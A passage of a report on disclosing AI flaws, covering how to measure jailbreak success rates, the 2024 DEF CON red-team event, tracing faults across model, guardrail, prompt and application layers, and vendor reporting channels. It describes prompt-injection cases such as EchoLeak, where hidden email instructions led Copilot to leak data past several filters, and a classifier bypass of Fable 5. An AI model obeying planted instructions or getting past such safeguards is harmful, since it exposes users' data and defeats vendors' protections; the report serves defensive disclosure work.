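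They also sent a small Llama 2 model plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Much of that jailbreak's apparent power may therefore have come from repetition.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts a prompt as successful only if every try works. A prompt that works half of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries and a 3% chance of working all five times. Either number could appear in a report as the "attack success rate".

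Averages over several prompts can also mislead, because each prompt has its own unknown chance of success, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes in its model. If fifty prompts each work 2% of the time, about 43 of them will work at least once in 100 tries each. If one prompt always works and the other 49 never do, the average is also 2%, but the vendor has one very reliable attack to deal with. A report therefore needs a separate count for each prompt.

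Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a flaw appears. Six successes in 20 tries suggest a rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 52%. With 60 successes in 200 tries, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%. Both intervals assume that the model, the settings and the grader stayed the same throughout. Two hundred tries in one hour may give a precise rate for that hour but predict the following week's rate poorly, so it is better to spread them over several days.

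### What the finder and the vendor can show

A finder has to report the failures along with the successes, and give the settings and dates for both. Two screenshots of a forbidden answer could come from three tries or three thousand. The finder should also disclose the tries made while searching for a prompt that works. Someone who tests fifty prompts ten times each and reports the best one will usually overstate how often it works, because its top result was partly luck. Running the chosen prompt again and counting only the new tries corrects this.

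Collecting this much evidence may break a vendor's rules. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict benchmarking, or that they could plausibly use to restrict it. A vendor that asks for hundreds of tries should allow them.

Some vendors set a minimum success rate. When OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty programme for safety problems, it asked that any text that hijacks a user's AI agent work at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't specify how many tries a finder should make. With ten tries, a flaw with a true rate of exactly 50% would fall below that threshold 38% of the time. The threshold spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it seems too high for prompt injection. If a thousand people's agents read a malicious web page and the hidden instruction works on 10% of them, the attacker has about a hundred victims.

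After a fix, the vendor can never show that the flaw's rate is zero. If 300 tries don't trigger the flaw, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a flaw with that rate would not appear in 300 tries about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if no try triggers the flaw, its highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of tries, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tries.

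How much a clean retest proves also depends on how often the flaw appeared before. If a prompt used to work 30% of the time and now fails twenty times in a row, that is strong evidence that something has changed, because the old system would have produced such a run less than once in a thousand. If the prompt worked only 2% of the time, it would fail twenty times in a row two thirds of the time even without a fix. A vendor should therefore announce a limit, such as "below about 1% for this prompt, from 300 tries", instead of just saying "fixed".

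The vendor controls the servers, so it can keep the old version and run both versions under the same conditions. Outsiders could do this too if vendors let them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies every version by a fingerprint computed from its contents and keeps old versions available. Even a perfect replay of the finder's conversation would confirm only that the forbidden output occurred, so estimating how often it occurs would still take repeated tries.

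### The 2024 DEF CON event

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas had two days to produce evidence of this sort. The event, Generative Red Team 2, tried out Cattell and colleagues' flaw disclosure proposal. The organiser, AI Village, had them test OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes played the vendor and paid for reports that showed the model card needed changing.

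The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that the model could not meet. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a claim that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer doesn't contradict such a claim, as AI Village had warned when it announced the event.

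Participants therefore had to submit a set of prompts and results that showed a tendency. AI Village's *Rubric* asked whether the report described a violation of the card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound. Judges wanted to know how many prompts the participant had used, how they had chosen them, and how they had changed them. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* added that the vendor panel was "not interested in a small collection of jailbreak examples".

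Many participants sent jailbreak examples anyway. The panel made quick checks before a full review and returned most reports at that first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common problem was that a report gave a single example of a known type of failure, without evidence that it was systematic. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that finding one failure is easy, because even a model that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail about once in a hundred attempts.

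After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main bounty from $50 to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a valid single prompt that violated the card. The panel then judged the existing reports again and paid more than twenty bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, the panel stopped paying the lower bounty for them. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed a more general failure.

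The cheap bounty was still useful. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley says he arrived with little experience of language models and had to ask what a model card was. The reviewers asked him what failure rate the card gave and what rate he had observed. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results, and the reviewers asked for more. One of his successful reports showed that a simple change to prompts reduced the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%, and the panel added those figures to the model card. Farley won $2,350, and McGregor and colleagues believe that the participant who won that sum would have given up without the early $50 payments.

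The CSET researcher who won the prize for the best single report had asked OLMo about laws that did not exist. It summarised an invented Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". He submitted eight such prompts with the success rate of each, and the reviewers told him to submit twenty. His final report led the panel to add a warning that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

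The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, and McGregor and colleagues credit this with preventing participants from submitting only the failures. Without that record, participants could easily have cherry-picked results, even by accident. Suppose a model refuses 95% of toxic questions about every group, and a finder tests twenty groups with twenty questions each. There is a 79% chance that at least one group will get three or more bad answers, for an apparent refusal rate of 85% or less. A report on that group alone would seem convincing, but with a complete log the panel would also see the other nineteen. The panel also checked some of the data directly and found several reports whose arguments did not match it.

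Vendors can also choose flattering numbers. AI Village, which had warned of "lying with statistics" on both sides, promised to publish every report, appeal, prompt and reply. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* offers bounties for the follow-up event to people who show that the tests behind a model card are incomplete or wrong.

Several security researchers learned to write statistical reports in two days, but they needed a lot of help. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without in-person conversations. The software gave participants no way to label replies as harmful or harmless, and automatic scoring caused more confusion than it resolved. Reviewers also had to decide whether replies were harmful when that depended on the user's intentions or culture, a difficulty that CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) noted too. Many of the jailbreaks were easier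 than they should have been because the organisers had connected the filter in an unexpectedly permissive way.

### When one success is enough

The DEF CON rules would be counterproductive for some outputs. If a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, few people would want the finder to collect nineteen more examples before telling the developer. An attacker may need only one usable answer and can automate the retries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that one refusal doesn't rule out a harmful reply to the same request later. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers often want an "existence proof", a single example showing that a model can do something, and don't need to know how often it does.

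Measuring how often a jailbreak works can leave the finder with a growing collection of dangerous material. This is a good reason for the vendor to accept the report after one success, and probably to tell the finder to stop there. The vendor can measure the rate itself, and it still needs the rate to decide which of several such reports to work on first. Anyone can use a jailbreak that works every other time, but one that works once in ten thousand tries takes far more effort and gives the vendor thousands of chances to notice the attacker and close the account. The attacker also has to pick out the one correct answer. Some apparent successes under heavy repetition may be incoherent text that a grader wrongly counted as successes.

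Severity should come first, so a small chance of weapon instructions deserves attention before a large chance of rude language. When flaws are similarly severe, the more frequent one should usually take priority. Consistency also affects which prompts OpenAI pays for. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. A prompt that worked on each question 80% of the time would succeed on all ten in a single pass only about 11% of the time.

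### A model evidence section

For most flaws, the evidence should let the vendor repeat the test and work out the rate independently. In the following example, a hypothetical jailbreak makes the travel agency's booking assistant reveal other customers' bookings. The researcher owns both accounts involved, so the test exposes no real customer's data.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Booking assistant on the agency's public website, which shows no model version |
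| Dates | 2 November 2026, 09:00–11:00 UTC; 9 November 2026, 18:00–20:00 UTC |
| Account and settings | New free account in English, no saved instructions, a new chat for every try; users cannot see or change the temperature |
| Prompt | Exact text in an encrypted attachment |
| Definition of success | The reply contains the hotel or dates of a booking in the researcher's second account |
| Grading | Two people read every reply separately; they disagreed about 6, which count as failures |
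| Tries | 203, including 3 that timed out and do not count |
| Results | 60 successes and 140 failures: 34 successes in 100 tries on 2 November, 26 in 100 on 9 November |
| Estimated rate | 30%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 37% |
| Comparison | The same request without the jailbreak: no successes in 100 tries |
| Choice of prompt | Best of 14 prompts after ten tries each; the results above exclude those 140 tries |
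| Log | Every prompt, reply and time, including those for the 13 discarded prompts |
| Suggested retest | 300 tries over at least two days; no successes would put the rate for this prompt below about 1% |
| Still unknown | Whether the fault lies in the model, the system prompt, the guardrail or the agency's own code |

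## Finding which part of the system is at fault

The researcher who got the travel agency's booking assistant to reveal another customer's booking knows how often this happens, but not why. The model may comply too easily, the guardrail may miss the request, the system prompt may lack a rule, or the agency's code may give the model bookings it should not have access to. The cause determines who can fix the flaw, and therefore who should get the report.

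### What a flaw in each layer looks like

If the fault is in the weights, the same behaviour should appear in other products that use the model, and through the developer's API without the agency's prompt or tools. Only the developer can retrain a model that it keeps on its own servers, so the developer needs to know about the fault. Responsibility is less clear when anyone can download the weights. The agency could retrain its own copy, and may already have done so to make the assistant better at handling bookings. If it has, someone has to test the original model too, because the retraining may have weakened the copy's refusals.

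An attack can succeed because a guardrail misses it or because the application doesn't act on the guardrail's detection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter, for example, detects attacks, but the customer's application still has to block the prompt or respond in some other way (Microsoft, 2025). The filter's supplier should hear about missed attacks, while the application's developer is responsible for ignored detections. Many developers run their own guardrails. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded detection, because the problem was too severe for a patch.

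A flaw in the system prompt appears in one product and goes away when someone rewrites the prompt. The agency wrote the booking assistant's prompt, so it can add a missing rule or remove a contradictory one. The developer is likewise responsible for its own chatbot's prompt. But a rule in a system prompt is just more text for the model to follow, and Microsoft counts system prompts among the defences that make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out.

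The application includes the code around the model, the tools the model can use, and any documents it retrieves. Typical flaws are a booking search that returns everybody's records, or an email tool that sends messages without asking the user. The agency can repair its own code, but if another company supplies the tool, that company needs the report as well. If a retrieved document, such as a hotel's web page, contains hidden instructions, someone should tell the hotel, which may be unaware of them.

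### Changing one layer at a time

To find which layer is at fault, testers keep the attacker's prompt fixed and change one thing at a time, running each version enough times to estimate how often the attack succeeds. They start with the product as customers use it. They then switch off the guardrail, replace the system prompt, substitute another model and restrict the tools, restoring the original setup after each change. They also send the prompt directly to the same model through its API, without the rest of the product. The model has no bookings to reveal on its own, so the testers include made-up ones and tell it to keep them private.

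The figures in this table are invented to show what the agency might find if it ran these tests on the jailbreak that works 30% of the time.

| Version tested | Successes in 200 tries (invented) | Attack success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Product as customers use it | 60 | 30% |
| Guardrail off | 66 | 33% |
| Stricter system prompt | 54 | 27% |
| Another developer's model | 18 | 9% |
| Booking search limited to the signed-in customer | 0 | 0% |
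| Same model through the bare API, with made-up bookings | 70 | 35% |

With 200 tries per version, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be chance. The guardrail and the wording of the system prompt therefore make no clear difference to this attack. The choice of model matters, since the other model leaks much less often. The behaviour also occurs through the bare API, without any of the agency's software.

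Fixing the booking search matters even more, because once it returns only the signed-in customer's records, the model has nobody else's booking to reveal. The agency can confirm this by reading its own code instead of relying on 200 tries without a leak. The agency should get the report first because it can stop the leak by itself. The developer should also be told that its model reveals information it was instructed to keep private.

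If the rate had jumped to 90% with the guardrail off, the guardrail would have been providing most of the protection. If the bare API had produced no leaks, the agency's prompt or code would have been the more likely cause.

If an attack's success rate stays high whichever model is in use, that suggests a fault in a tool. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack in which the updated version of a tool performs an unwanted action as part of its normal operation. The attack worked in at least 80% of runs for each of 28 combinations of model and agent framework, the software that connects a model to the tools it can act through. The success rate of another attack, which needed the model to follow added instructions, ranged from 0% to 100% across the same combinations. A consistently high rate doesn't prove that a tool is faulty, because different models can share a weakness.

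Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, isolated the model's contribution on a larger scale. They took ten agents, each frozen at the moment its model receives the attacker's text, and sent the same attacks to 34 models, five times each. They ran every agent with a weak system prompt, with a stronger one, and with the weak prompt plus a check in which the same model acted as a judge. One model was safest under all three conditions, which suggests that some of the difference between products comes from the model.

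Even so, the comparison could not fully separate the model from the system around it. A call to a closed model usually passes through the provider's guardrails, so the comparison was between whole systems from some companies and model weights alone from others. The agency's "bare API" test has the same weakness.

Testers should also send ordinary requests to each version, since a defence can make attacks fail by preventing the agent from doing much. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports results for 40 attacks on a workplace agent. When the agent used GPT-4o mini, a defence called CaMeL cut the attacks' success rate from 45% to 5%, but the agent's score for completing its users' tasks also fell, from 70% to 32.5%.

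### When the layers affect each other

Changing one layer at a time can give the wrong answer if the effect of one layer depends on another. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in a test online shop and tested two shopping agents in it, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two different models. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate from about 42% to 69% in NanoBrowser, but only from 53% to 54% in BrowserUse. Whether the model appears to be at fault therefore depends on which agent is used for the test.

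In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the framework. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0%, 45.8% and 48.6% of the time in the three frameworks. Each framework had at most 120 test cases, so these differences could be due to chance. The result from Wang and colleagues is therefore better evidence that the layers interact.

Safeguards can also hide each other's effects. If the guardrail and the system prompt would each stop an attack alone, turning off just one changes nothing, and a tester may conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but four layers with two settings each make 16 combinations, or 3,200 tries at 200 per combination. A vendor could reasonably do this for a serious flaw, but few outsiders could.

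### The filter at DEF CON

At the 2024 DEF CON event, even the people playing the vendor misunderstood how the layers fitted together. The vast majority of reports on OLMo and its filter, WildGuard, were about how harmful content was filtered. McGregor and colleagues explain that when WildGuard detected a harmful request, it triggered a second prompt asking OLMo to refuse, rather than replacing the answer with a refusal as one would expect. OLMo might not comply, so a harmful answer could get through even after WildGuard had correctly recognised the request as harmful.

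The panel noticed this only while processing reports, and participants could not see the setting. Many of their reports therefore looked like evidence about OLMo or WildGuard but partly reflected how the organisers had connected the two. Rerunning the same prompts with a guaranteed refusal would have shown how much the connection contributed. Retraining OLMo might also have improved the results, but correcting the setting would have been more direct.

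McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe how the whole system performs, not just the model. This is right for users, who deal only with the whole system. Finders would also need to know how the parts connect, and companies may not want to publish that information.

### What an outside finder cannot see

A researcher testing a live product can usually change only the prompt. The chat window doesn't show the system prompt or the retrieved documents, and a refusal can look the same whether it came from the model or from a filter. The researcher could imitate the booking assistant using the developer's API, but would have to guess which model and settings the agency uses, so a jailbreak that works on the imitation is only weak evidence about the real product.

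Vendors can make the faulty part easier to find by sharing information about their systems. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores and details of its safeguards so they could choose targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". Ordinary finders rarely get such access. Reporting forms also often miss details that finders do have. According to *FLARE-AI*, developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

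Diagnosis can be hard even for a vendor. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. In an independent audit described by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first. The symptoms she reported closely matched what Anthropic later found, but only Anthropic could confirm the causes.

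Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of replies. These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The API was unaffected, which pointed to a fault in the products built around the model.

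Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because its staff were using different builds from those the public used. The bug took more than a week to find. Engineers also removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and in one test the new instruction lowered performance by 3%.

This was a decline in quality, not a security flaw, but the same difficulties would arise with a jailbreak. Anthropic controlled every layer and still needed weeks to find the cause. Outside finders should therefore describe the tests they could run and leave the diagnosis open. If they confidently blame the model, the agency may just forward the report to the developer.

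### EchoLeak: a closed path and a susceptible model

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs had discovered. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could pass confidential information to the sender without the employee clicking anything.

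*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the published evidence, describes how several safeguards failed in succession. A classifier missed the hidden instructions, a filter left a dangerous link in Copilot's reply, and a rule restricting which sites the chat window could contact still let the data out through one of Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory identifies it as CVE-2025-32711, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks.

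EchoLeak depended on both the model and the application. The model followed instructions in an email that it should have treated only as information. The application had put a stranger's email alongside confidential files, then automatically loaded an address from the model's reply. Reddy and Gujral mention only changes to the application, neither of which requires a different model. Microsoft reportedly began removing certain links and images from external content, and gave customers ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

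This fits the approach Microsoft described the following month. It called prompt injection an inherent risk of language models and said it designs products so that some injections can succeed without harming customers. Where it can, it blocks the harmful effect with fixed rules that don't depend on the model's behaviour. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend.

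Fixed rules seem the right priority, because nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction. But the rules have to cover every route by which data could leave the system, and in EchoLeak the rule about approved sites had a gap.

A year later, in June 2026, Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 to SearchLeak, another flaw that could have let an attacker steal emails and files through Copilot after one click on a genuine Microsoft link, as The Next Web reported. The Cloud Security Alliance published an account by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describing a chain of three weaknesses that began with a form of prompt injection. SearchLeak took a different route from EchoLeak, and Microsoft may have changed the underlying model in between, so it was not a clean retest. But Copilot was evidently still following planted instructions after Microsoft had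 closed the path EchoLeak used.

An advisory that only calls such a flaw "fixed" could make customers overconfident. It should identify the path the vendor closed and warn customers if the model can still follow planted instructions.

### When each company can blame the other

Copilot used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft took responsibility for EchoLeak and repaired its own product. A small travel agency might instead decline responsibility, saying correctly that it didn't train the model and can't retrain it. The developer could reply, also correctly, that it had warned customers about prompt injection and that the agency gave the model access to everybody's bookings anyway.

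Guidance for companies that build on models gives much of the work to these deployers. Microsoft tells them to expect some prompt injections to succeed, to give agents as few privileges as possible and to check risky actions with the user. NVIDIA also places the fault in applications when it argues against assigning CVE numbers to models. Bazinska and colleagues call these weaknesses "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because following instructions in ordinary language is what makes a model useful.

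There is a good case for making deployers responsible, since they decide what a model can reach, but developers can help too. When Wei and colleagues ran five models in the same framework, attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of the time against GPT-5.1. A more resistant model also protects products whose owners never read the guidance. Bazinska and colleagues were contacting every affected model provider before releasing their attack data, so that the providers could make changes.

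A finder who can't tell which company is at fault should usually start with the one that runs the product. That company can see more of the layers than the finder and can turn off a dangerous tool immediately. If the same behaviour appears through the bare API, the finder should also report it to the model's developer, leaving out the product company's private details. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions should go to the developer from the start, because the product's own code probably has little to do with it and the same prompt may work in other products.

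Each report should mention the other, since the finder can't assume that the first company will pass the report on. *FLARE-AI* notes that people who find flaws involving several parties get little guidance on whom to tell. If the companies still disagree, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can ask each to run the test that only it can do. The agency can restrict its booking search and try the prompt again, and the developer can run the same prompt on the model with its own guardrails switched off.

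## How vendors receive and grade reports

After deciding which company to tell, a finder has to reach someone there who can act on the report. When intake works well, the company provides a clear channel, checks that the report is in scope, acknowledges it, reproduces the behaviour, grades its severity, assigns it to a team and tells the finder what it has decided. The curl project does this with seven people and one private channel. AI companies have far more staff, but reports about their models can get lost at any of these steps.

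### Finding a channel

*FLARE-AI* compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belonged to developers, two of them to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. The others belonged to security organisations, such as CERT/CC and CISA, or to groups that collect reports of AI failures. In the summer of 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including both senders and recipients of such reports.

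Many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one applied to their flaw. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The paper suggests this confusion partly explains why so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

The systems also asked for very different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form had four required fields, while CISA's had up to 20. Only three of the twelve systems let the finder stay anonymous. Nine offered a way to disclose the flaw publicly, and eight coordinated with other organisations. (The Anthropic form in the comparison seems to have closed since then, because Anthropic now sends everyone to its bug bounty.)

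Recipients want detail, but every extra question gives a finder another reason to give up. Even the longer reporting forms often had no separate fields for the model's version and the access route. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, though recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

Some evidence is illegal to send. If a model generates sexual images of children, the finder may commit a crime just by keeping them or attaching them to a report. Few of the systems gave any guidance on this.

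The researchers built their own form, also called FLARE-AI. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the finder sees a referral to the proper authorities and cannot submit the form. Other finders see only the questions relevant to their case. They must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30 if they want to give more detail.

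The finder can download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators and incident databases and have the system send it. The report is machine-readable, so the system can add the developer of any model listed in it to the recipients. This would save a lot of work for someone whose jailbreak affects five companies' models. The system can't make any of those companies act on the report, and the researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

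### What the large developers accept

A report that reaches the right company may still be out of scope. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main bug bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code. Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it announced in March 2026, including those that only make a model use rude language. It may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A harmful flaw with no clear fix could therefore fail to qualify.

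Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety testing non-profit FAR.AI, have both reported jailbreaks to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for jailbreak reports. The table below combines their findings with rules the companies published between May and July 2026.

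| Company | Route for a jailbreak report | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programme for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks | Open to anyone; unpaid; no non-disclosure agreement | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Anthropic | Bounty for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | By application; non-disclosure agreement | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
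| Anthropic | Email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems | Enough detail to repeat the behaviour | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Bounty for universal jailbreaks about biology | By application; non-disclosure agreement; $50,000 reward | OpenAI (2026) |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No place to describe the method | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability disclosure programme | Jailbreaks out of scope | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
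| xAI | Email address | Outside the bounty programme | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

The Fable 5 programme is the most open of these. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected vendors. Anthropic set it up after the US government had forced it to withdraw the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains the difference between the programme and Anthropic's much more restrictive weapons bounty. The timing supports their inference, although a company could also have good reasons to be more secretive about biological weapons than about software bugs.

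Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about such weapons. That is a little too strong, since Anthropic gives an email address. But Anthropic's promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers appear in a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher who emails one can't be sure that either applies.

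Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to report them through the tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

They tried two of Google's reporting tools. A thumbs-down button let them label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" but sent no acknowledgement and gave them no way to follow what happened next. A form for reporting unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Both tools are for complaints about a particular answer, so neither gives someone with a universal jailbreak a way to explain how it works.

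Google has a reasonable case against paying for every jailbreak, since people can mass-produce them, as they did at DEF CON. But it could accept technical reports without paying for them. Google also argues that fixes take a long time, but its engineers should know about a problem even if it takes years to solve, so slow fixes don't justify making finders use a feedback button.

### Between acknowledgement and reply

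In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address xAI gives for such problems. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. One case can't show how often xAI ignores reports, but the danger he reported was about as serious as any a jailbreak can pose.

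Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may have a legal motive for this kind of silence. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later backed away from the bill.

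The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any company ignored a report for that reason. Ignoring a report is also a poor way to avoid creating a record, because the finder keeps a copy and an automated reply helps prove that the message arrived. A court might well think worse of a company that received a warning about chemical weapons and did nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that understaffing or disorganisation may also be to blame, and these seem more likely explanations for xAI's silence. Lawyers could still discourage engineers from discussing a report in writing, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

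If the company reads the report, someone has to reproduce the behaviour and check whether it is new. In its bounty program, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a vulnerability, and it counts several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause as one. For example, it is working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt and warns that, in the meantime, it will probably close further reports about the prompt as duplicates.

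A rule for closing duplicate reports would be difficult to apply to jailbreaks. Two prompts with very different wording may exploit the same weakness, and two similar prompts may exploit different ones. The vendor may not know whether two reports share a weakness until it has tried a fix. If it closes the later report as a duplicate before then, it may never test whether the fix also works against the later prompt.

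The report then has to reach a team that will take responsibility for it. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, which should help some misdirected reports reach the right team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew inside companies to get their findings to the right team, and most finders don't know anyone there. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, so it has better access than almost anybody. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't promise to act.

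### What a severity grade measures

Severity grades help a vendor decide which report to work on first. Software companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gave the WinRAR bug its 7.8 out of 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns AI companies against relying on a single number in the same way. The basic CVSS score estimates how bad a vulnerability could be in theory, but leaves out whether attackers are using it and how important the affected machine is. CISA has stopped using these scores to set patching deadlines for US government agencies.

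The severity of a jailbreak can depend on the product. A jailbroken customer service chatbot may only embarrass its owner, but a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers could shut them down.

For agents, a grader can look at what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L6 that a program calculates from the agent's logs. The program checks each action for misuse of privileges, access beyond the scope of the task, and irreversible damage, and the worst action sets the grade. An agent that does only what its user asked gets L0, while one that emails private content to an outsider and then deletes the sent message gets L6, because the deletion makes the leak worse.

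This exposed a defence that had an attack success rate of zero but still let the agent leak something outside its task. A panel of language models gave grades similar to the program's but tended to miss chains of actions that got worse step by step. The program is also useful in a dispute, because a finder and a vendor who run it on the same log will get the same grade.

Logs are less useful when the harmful output is text or code for a person to use, because its severity depends on what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't do before. People can disagree about that even after reading the same output. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline for over two weeks because of such a disagreement.

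### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only a few trusted organisations got Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but it had classifiers that blocked requests for dangerous help with hacking.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Up to this point it was ordinary private disclosure between two companies, and Amazon was also one of Anthropic's largest investors.

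On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. It then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

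Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have prevented the episode by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the problem as isolated. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and fairly simple, and that people could get the same results from other models.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, agreed that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter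 against the restrictions.

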